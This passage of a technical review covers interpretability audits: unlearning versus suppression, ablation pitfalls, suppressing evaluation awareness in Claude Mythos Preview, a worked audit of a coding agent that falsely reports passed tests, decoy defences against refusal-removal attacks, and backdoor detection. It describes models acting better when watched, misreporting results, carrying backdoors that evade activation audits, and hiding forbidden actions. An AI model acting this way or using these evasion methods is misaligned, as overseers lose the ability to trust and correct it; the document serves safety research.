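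The networks in this experiment differ greatly from language models, and the researchers mostly imposed the opposed arrangement of A and B. When networks formed their own representations, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs if they occurred independently, and in 48% in the setting where they occurred together least often. The experiment still gives a reason for caution about language models, because the need to preserve general ability favors unlearning methods that suppress entangled knowledge at the output. Deleting that knowledge could lower scores on other tasks.

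Some neurons in real models support more than one fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling this neuron to weaken the first fact would also remove support for the second.

### Ablating the place where a fact seems to be

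Facts are also spread over many neurons, which makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. As they removed more, the probability of the correct answer fell step by step.

If a researcher had ablated only one neuron that clearly contributes to a fact, the model would usually still have answered correctly. The gradual decline does not show whether the remaining neurons were already contributing enough or contributed more after others were ablated. Conditional co-ablation could help identify any backups among them.

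When enough neurons are removed, the model may still give a plausible answer. After researchers intervened on the neurons that recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It still had related knowledge and gave an answer consistent with it. A model can likewise answer an unlearning test wrongly while retaining most of the related knowledge.

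Ablation can also mislead in a model that has already gone through unlearning. If the model's score is at chance, ablating the neurons that store the knowledge won't lower it, because of the same floor effect as in the pain experiments. A researcher would first have to undo the suppressor, or use a measure that still detects the knowledge, such as the ranking of full answers.

### Rephrased questions

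Testers can also recover hidden knowledge without access to a model's internals. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, found that models that seemed to have forgotten specific information on standard tests could still produce it in response to changed questions or strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests.

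That figure is the maximum across conditions, so it does not show the result for a typical one. But prompts do not change the weights, so if a prompt does not reveal the answer and the answer is too specific to guess, a model that produces it must already have had the information. The result shows that the standard questions were too narrow, but it cannot identify what had kept the model from giving the answer.

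Information that a model was trained to forget can also appear in its written reasoning. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models left traces of supposedly forgotten knowledge in their intermediate steps but not in their final answers. A test that checks only final answers would miss these traces.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

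Researchers suspected that unlearning was superficial well before they could look inside the models. One test is to retrain the model on the forgotten material and see how quickly the knowledge returns. However, a model that answers correctly afterwards may have learned the fact during retraining instead of retaining it through unlearning.

Deeb and Roger solved this problem in 2024 by splitting the facts. They assumed an attacker who has some of the facts the model was supposed to forget and retrains the model on them. They then tested the model on other facts of the same kind, which nobody could work out from the first group. Accuracy on these facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com).

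*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* uses four sets of facts, one of which pairs random names with random years of birth. The researchers first taught these pairs to the models. Because the years are random, knowing when one invented person was born doesn't help a model work out when another was. Suppose a model has to forget 200 of these birth years, and an attacker retrains it on 100 of them. If the model then gets most of the other 100 right, the information was still in the weights, because a model that had lost it could only guess.

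The tests covered quite different methods, including RMU; gradient difference, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the forbidden text while predicting harmless text as well as before; and training on wrong answers. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) has since used the same split between facts, and argues that methods relying only on ordinary gradient training deactivate a capability without removing it.

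The difference between relearning and self-repair matters for an experiment that seems to show a model regrowing a bad behaviour. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. Deception here meant giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one. Each cycle used SAEs to find up to 50 features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, deleted them, and trained the model for several epochs only on false statements. The deception score dropped sharply after every deletion, came back during every round of training, and showed no lasting decline after ten cycles.

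Kapelko calls this functional regeneration and cites the Hydra effect as a precedent. But the behaviour returned only after the model was retrained on it, so the experiment does not show self-repair. It is also weak evidence that the knowledge survived the deletions, because the retraining used the same kind of statement that the experiment was trying to remove, without the held-out facts that Deeb and Roger used. The score is also a problem because it measures how active the chosen features are, not how often the model gives false answers.

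The damage from the cycles is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko takes this as a sign that the deception features also serve legitimate purposes. However, most of the rise came during the training phases, and repeated training on 1,000 false statements could harm a small model without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that runs with random features deleted would strengthen the evidence. A run with the same training and no deletions would help just as much.

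The study does show that retraining can change a model's representations enough that old feature numbers no longer fit. This happened in an early version, where Kapelko blocked the same numbered features in every cycle and perplexity jumped to 120 after the first round of training. Anyone who finds a "knowledge feature" before unlearning and looks for it afterwards could run into the same problem, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

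### Evidence that would separate removal from suppression

The natural standard for removal is an otherwise identical model that never saw the dangerous material. If unlearning worked, the unlearned model should be hard to tell apart from that one on every test, including tests that try to bring the knowledge back. This standard is stricter than requiring a chance score of 25%. It is also fairer, because a model without the dangerous knowledge may still beat chance by using harmless general knowledge or clues in the wording of some questions.

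| Test | Result if the knowledge is gone | Result if a suppressor hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank full answers, rephrase the questions | Same as the comparison model | Better than the comparison model |
| Remove the suspected suppressor | No gain beyond the comparison model | Correct answers return |
| Train on unrelated material | No gain beyond the comparison model | Correct answers may return |
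| Train on some of the forgotten facts | Learns those, and only guesses the others | The others return too |

The tests need controls. An edit that raises the score should raise it more than a random edit of the same size does, without changing scores on other subjects. The model should also give explanations that support the recovered answers. Without these checks, an edit that only makes the model more willing to answer could be mistaken for one that recovers knowledge, as with the absolute-value edit in the small network.

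One well-controlled recovery is enough to show that the knowledge was still there, but a failed attempt rules out only the kind of hiding that the test could undo. This was the case with the ILU-RMU model, where removing refusals changed nothing. Confidence that the knowledge is gone requires many different attempts that all fail, and a comparison model that fails in the same way.

Most public models have no comparison model, because building one means repeating the original training. Testing with invented facts takes less compute, since the model from before it was trained on those facts can serve as the comparison. However, facts added by brief training may be easier to remove than knowledge that appeared thousands of times in training.

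Anthropic has made the full comparison with a method called GRAM, which prepares for removal during training. The researchers trained a model on web text, code and scientific papers, and directed what it learned about each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on that data. When the researchers retrained the model on a small amount of malicious data, as an attacker might, it resisted retraining about as well as a model trained on filtered data. Developers cannot apply GRAM to a model they have already trained, but the result shows that removal can meet the stricter standard.

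## What audits based on interventions can conclude

Developers already use interventions in safety assessments, for example to study evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will get results that are too favourable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. To see how much evaluation awareness matters, Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and checked whether the model behaved worse.

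### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

The researchers built three vectors from closely matched prompt pairs. The first contrasts agents that recognise a test with agents that do not. The second contrasts monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasts agents that act differently when observed with agents that act differently when unobserved. They subtracted these vectors at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average size of the residual stream in the middle layer. Much stronger steering would have produced degenerate text.

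They then ran automated audits, in which simulated users put the model through risky scenarios and a grader scored its behavior. As controls, they subtracted vectors made from pairs of sentences with no safety content, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and the model mentioned being tested less often. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Cooperation with harmful system prompts rose less, and effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic's summary attributes the increase to all three vectors, but its more detailed account says "the other" vectors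 had smaller or nonsignificant effects and doesn't make clear which vector was the exception.

The worrying interpretation is that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested, but the vectors may also carry caution about harm. Safety tests contain many harmful requests, so a model could represent "this is a test" and "this user has bad intentions" in overlapping ways. In one scenario, a user of an imaginary darknet shop tried to buy weapons-grade uranium, and Anthropic's tool for translating activations into words described the situation as a safety evaluation "with escalating user manipulation". Subtracting such a representation could make the model less suspicious of the user, whether or not recognizing a test affects its behavior.

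The train vectors help to rule out a third explanation, that any push of this size makes the model behave worse. They cannot separate the other two, because they contain neither testing nor harm. Tests that could do so are easy to describe:

| Test | If the model behaves worse when it feels unobserved | If the vectors carry caution about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vectors during real misuse attempts that the model does not take for tests | Little change | Cooperation still rises |
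| Ask the steered model how harmful each request is | Same ratings | Lower ratings |
| Take out the part of each vector that overlaps with a harm direction, then steer again | Effect remains | Effect shrinks |
| Make the scenarios more realistic, without steering | Misbehaviour rises | Little change |

In Anthropic's other measurements, scenarios with especially high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness did not have obviously different alignment scores. This is weak evidence against the worrying interpretation, though the scenarios also differed in many other ways. The effect was concentrated in misuse, which fits a loss of caution fairly well, but the same pattern would appear if the model refused mainly to impress its testers.

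Anthropic found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of audit turns and clear signs in 7.6%, so a fixed subtraction may also have removed more of the representation than was present in many turns. The worrying interpretation would be more convincing if the increase in misuse came mostly from turns that originally showed awareness.

### False conclusions from each possible result

When an auditor removes a feature, the behaviour can fall, stay the same or rise, and the obvious interpretation of each result may be wrong.

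| Result | Tempting conclusion | Other ways to get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls | The feature causes the behaviour, and removing it makes the model safer | General damage; evasive or garbled answers that a grader counts as safe; a replacement value that reverses the signal |
| Behaviour stays the same | The feature is irrelevant | Backups or weaker suppression; a feature that was inactive on the test prompts; a behaviour that was already absent; a concept split among several features |
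| Behaviour rises | The feature protects against the behaviour, so strengthening it will help | Overshoot; a harm feature that also triggers refusal; later parts that overcompensate; rescaling |

The conclusion in the last row is risky because dual-role features can have opposite effects at different strengths. For the middle row, an auditor can check in the intact model whether the feature is inactive or the behaviour is absent. The other possibilities in that row require further experiments.

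### Random features as a baseline

Removing almost anything from a network can stop it from giving its usual answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured how often this happens in Gemma-2-2B. They started from attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To change the answer from Austin to another capital, they suppressed features labelled with Dallas, Texas or Austin and amplified the corresponding features for the other state.

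They repeated each swap with the same number of features in each layer, chosen at random from outside the labelled groups. For swaps at the standard strength, the table gives the percentage in which the original answer disappeared and the percentage in which the intended new answer appeared.

| Subject | Original gone, labelled features | Original gone, random features | New answer, labelled features | New answer, random features |
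|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8 | 83.4 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
| Authors of books | 64.4 | 88.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Founders of companies | 64.4 | 87.4 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Painters | 37.8 | 74.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

Random features suppressed the answer in 74 to 88% of cases, more often than the labelled ones in three of the four subjects. An auditor who saw only that the answer disappeared could have taken this as confirmation of nearly any label. Producing a particular new answer is much harder, because the amplified features have to represent that answer. After Birardi and Paulo tuned the steering strength and the choice of feature groups, the labelled features succeeded in 19 to 78% of swaps, depending on the subject, while tuned random features succeeded in at most 8%.

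These interventions were unusually heavy. Birardi and Paulo added −2 times each suppressed feature's normal contribution, which by itself reverses the feature instead of removing it, and amplified other features by a factor of 20. Random features can have much less effect when the intervention is weaker. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, simply removed SAE features from Gemma-2-9B and found that removing random sets changed only 1% of its true-or-false answers. Because random-feature baselines can be as far apart as 1% and 88%, every audit needs to measure its own.

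Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that they used to detect truth from a model's activations while the model was following an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in each affected the model's answer. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%. Choosing features on half the data and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing random features in that test changed only 1.0% of answers. A probe can therefore detect a concept accurately through features that have little effect on what the model does.

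An ablation can also change a model's answers without making them more honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and four from "false" to "true", but accuracy did not improve. An auditor who counted only changed answers might have concluded that the ablation had removed deception, when it had mostly biased the model towards answering "false". Checking that every answer was still a valid "true" or "false" would not have caught this, because a model that always answers "false" passes that check.

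An auditor who wants stronger evidence from a random baseline needs to test more random features, each on the full set of prompts. With 20 random features, an ordinary feature has a one in 21 chance of having a larger effect than all of them. The random features should also resemble the suspect feature in layer, activation frequency and activation strength.

The controls also have to follow the same rules as the main test. In an early version of their study, Birardi and Paulo compared labelled features with the most influential features in the graph. The influential features seemed to work for 63 to 82% of starting states, but only because the procedure had assigned them the labels and selected the best labelled subset each time. Without those advantages, they worked for 2 to 12%.

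As a further check, auditors can train a second SAE from a different random starting point and look for the same feature. Li (2026) did this for image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li paired features from two SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions, removed each member of the pair separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. The changes nearly matched for only 12 to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. The percentages may differ for language models, but the experiment shows that an ablation result can depend on one training run of the SAE. Auditors can screen pairs with little computation by comparing what the two features add at the edited layer. In Li's experiment, this comparison wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

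### Doses, frozen parts and pairs

Testing an intervention at a single strength doesn't show how its effect varies with strength, and the relationship may not be linear. Birardi and Paulo found that the usual amplification of 20 was often too strong, and that most successful swaps used values near 2.4 or 6.9. For one group of prompts about Oklahoma, the model typically began its answer with a fragment of programming code at the standard strength, but produced "Oklahoma City" at a strength of 5. Removing more features also doesn't always change more answers. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the number of changed answers peaked at about 96 shared features and then declined, because the additional features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

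An audit should test the feature at several strengths below and above its normal value. For a unit with a clear pair of opposite states, auditors can use the dose law to find the neutral strength. Each added strength requires another full set of responses, and tests far outside the normal range reveal more about how the model breaks down than about how it normally works.

Holding later components at their normal values shows whether they were masking an effect of the ablation. This takes at least two runs per prompt, one to record the normal values and one to apply them, and the auditor has to choose which components to hold. The method works best at a single point in a fixed text, because once the altered model writes something different, the recorded values no longer match the text. Holding components fixed also puts the model in a state that would never occur in use, so the test explains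 a result but does not predict how the released model will behave.

Removing two parts together can reveal a backup without freezing anything, but the number of pairs grows quickly. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Conditional co-ablation avoids testing most of them by using the same first part in every pair, but it will miss a backup that appears only after three parts are removed.

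### Scoring whole responses

Audits often use a score at the first token because it is precise and takes little compute. This score can misclassify a response that later switches between compliance and refusal. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, found that training without a penalty on the first token could produce a model that agreed to help and then refused mid-sentence. A score at the first token would count that response as compliance.

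A harm score alone is not enough to evaluate whole responses, because classifiers can score evasive, off-topic and meaningless replies as safe (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *INSEP* therefore also measures coherence, directness, general ability and how often a model refuses harmless requests.

A model can get a low harm score because it has stopped being useful. Muhamed and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B with a defence called latent adversarial training, then tried to remove its refusals. The attack succeeded 0% of the time, but the model's score for conversation quality had fallen from 7.92 to 1.00, and it answered only 0.4% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, compared with 98.0% before the defence. When an auditor removes a feature and harmful answers disappear, the model may likewise have stopped being useful.

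Grading complete responses takes more work than reading a logit, and graders make mistakes. Auditors can still use logits to search through many components, provided they test the few that matter on complete responses.

### What first-order attribution misses

Exact ablation is too expensive as a way to search every feature. OpenAI typically uses SAEs with 2 million features, and removing each one separately would take 2 million extra runs for every prompt and response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each activation changed slightly. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

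change in loss ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient. The first factor is how much each unit of distance from the average matters, assuming that rate is constant over the whole distance. The second factor is how far the feature is from its average.

That assumption fails if a later component has a threshold. In the invented example from the beginning, a feature adds 1 to a behaviour for every unit of strength, and a suppressor subtracts 3 for every unit above 1. At strength 1.2, the net score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so removing the feature lowers the score by 0.6, to zero. But the suppressor is active at 1.2, so the local rate of change is 1 − 3 = −2, and the estimated effect of removal is −2 × (0 − 1.2) = +2.4. The attribution estimate would therefore suggest a large reversal, even though actually ablating the feature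 lowers the score.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention a refinement called integrated gradients, which averages the rate over the whole path from the normal value to the replacement. In this example the average is 0.5, so the estimate becomes 0.5 × (0 − 1.2) = −0.6, which is exact. The refinement requires computing the gradient at several points along the path instead of at just one.

Attribution can miss silent backups for a different reason. If a feature is at its average value on a prompt, the second factor is zero, and so is the estimate, even if the feature would take over after something else failed. The method also measures only the probability of responses the model has already written, so it cannot show that removing a feature would replace a refusal with a warning or with an answer nobody had sampled.

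Attribution is still a useful way to choose candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took 35 pairs of good and bad responses from a model that OpenAI had trained on inaccurate health advice, and selected the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the good and bad responses. They also selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between that model and a well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. The researchers confirmed the effects by steering, which is an intervention, with random features as a baseline.

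### An audit of one suspect feature

This example, with invented numbers, shows how these checks fit together. A coding agent sometimes tells users that tests have passed when they have failed. An auditor suspects an SAE feature that is often active when this happens. She collects 800 tasks with failing tests, uses half to search for relevant components, and keeps the other half for the final measurements.

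The feature is active in 93% of the search tasks, so ablation has something to remove in most of them. The auditor fixes the text up to the point where the agent reports its results, then measures the logit of "passed" minus the logit of "failed". The feature's direct effect on this difference is +0.8, but removing the feature lowers the difference by only 0.1 because later parts of the model restore the other 0.7.

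To find them, the auditor removes the feature again while holding groups of later components at their normal values. The difference falls by 0.2 when she holds the later MLP layers and by 0.7 when she holds the later attention heads. She then tests the heads one at a time and finds that one head accounts for most of the repair. She treats this as a hypothesis and tests it on complete responses to the 400 tasks she has not used yet.

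| Condition | False report | Honest report | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80 | 312 | 8 |
| Feature removed | 84 | 306 | 10 |
| Head removed | 76 | 315 | 9 |
| Feature and head removed | 32 | 340 | 28 |
| Feature at twice its normal strength | 124 | 260 | 16 |
| Feature at three times its normal strength | 72 | 168 | 160 |

Removing the feature changes the rate of false reports from 20% to 21%. Removing 20 matched random features, one at a time, gives rates between 17% and 23%. If the audit had ended here, it would have concluded that the feature does not contribute to false reports.

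Removing the suspect feature and the head together lowers the rate of false reports to 8%. Removing the head with each of the 20 random features gives 16 to 22%, and removing the suspect feature with each of 20 random heads gives 17 to 23%. Removing both the suspect feature and the head also produces 20 more garbled responses, some of which might otherwise have been false reports. But even if all 20 are counted as false, the rate is 52 out of 400, or 13%, still below every control.

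Doubling the feature raises the rate to 31%, as expected if it promotes false reports. At triple strength the rate drops to 18% because the intervention garbles 160 of the 400 responses. False reports make up 30% of the other 240, about the same as at double strength.

On tasks like these, the auditor can conclude that the feature promotes false reports and that the head compensates when the feature is removed. She cannot conclude that removing both makes the agent honest, because 32 false reports remain and may have another cause. She also cannot tell whether the feature matters when the agent hides something other than a failed test. Besides the search, testing this one feature took 66 conditions and 26,400 complete responses.

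### Models built to mislead an intervention

The compensation described so far was accidental, but someone can also deliberately build a model so that ablation misses its target. Muhamed and colleagues do this to protect published models against attempts to remove their refusals. The usual attack is directional ablation, which relies on an estimate of the refusal direction, and their defence corrupts that estimate.

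It takes a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little and rewires them to read the refusal signal. When the signal is strong, each neuron writes a large vector, the decoy, at right angles to the refusal direction. If the refusal signal is a, the size of the decoy is

decoy = s × β × a² × σ(βa)

where s and β are constants and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. For large positive signals the decoy grows with the square of a, so doubling the refusal signal roughly quadruples the decoy, and on harmless prompts there is little of it. Suppose that harmful and safe prompts normally differ by 3 along the refusal direction, and that the decoy adds a difference of 20 along another (again, invented numbers). The estimated direction then has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the real one. An attacker who removes it removes mainly the decoy.

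In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defence reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 85.1% to 1.8%. Random decoys without further optimisation reduced it only to 72.3%. Using more prompts to estimate the direction did not reliably help the attack, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The attack succeeded 6 to 12% of the time in tests with between 32 and 1,024 prompts of each kind.

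The protection weakens when the attacker keeps trying. Muhamed and colleagues let the attacker remove a direction, estimate a new one with the earlier removals still in place, and repeat this for up to eight rounds. The attack's highest success rate was 65% against a version of the defence with more varied decoys, and 58% against the best defence that required retraining the model.

An auditor who ablated the apparent refusal direction in a model with decoys would see refusals continue and might conclude that refusal doesn't depend on any single direction. A developer could in principle use decoys to protect a harmful behaviour from an audit. Re-estimating the direction after each ablation is a sensible precaution. Access to earlier versions of the model, which the attackers in this study lacked, would help even more, because comparing the weights would reveal the rewired neurons.

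Brugere and colleagues defend refusal differently, by training the model until harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the estimated direction. For each layer, they measure how far apart the two groups are:

separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

Training reduces this number while rewarding the model for still refusing the requests it refused before and answering the ones it answered. In tests on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method had the best average overall score among seven defences. Refusal still works in these models, but it no longer depends on the difference that the attack measures, so a simple probe and a directional ablation could both miss a working mechanism. More generally, a behaviour can return while a feature stays clamped, so an audit has to keep measuring the behaviour as well as the feature.

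Research on backdoors shows how hard it is to find something without knowing where to look. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They learned steering vectors that produce the behaviour, then compared them with SAE features to guess the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a wider benchmark, in which some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The related post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to produce the same activations as a clean model, so an audit that compares activations may find nothing to investigate.

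Anthropic's interpretability researchers now rely more on such tools, but with reservations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its output may reveal less. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of its production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence.
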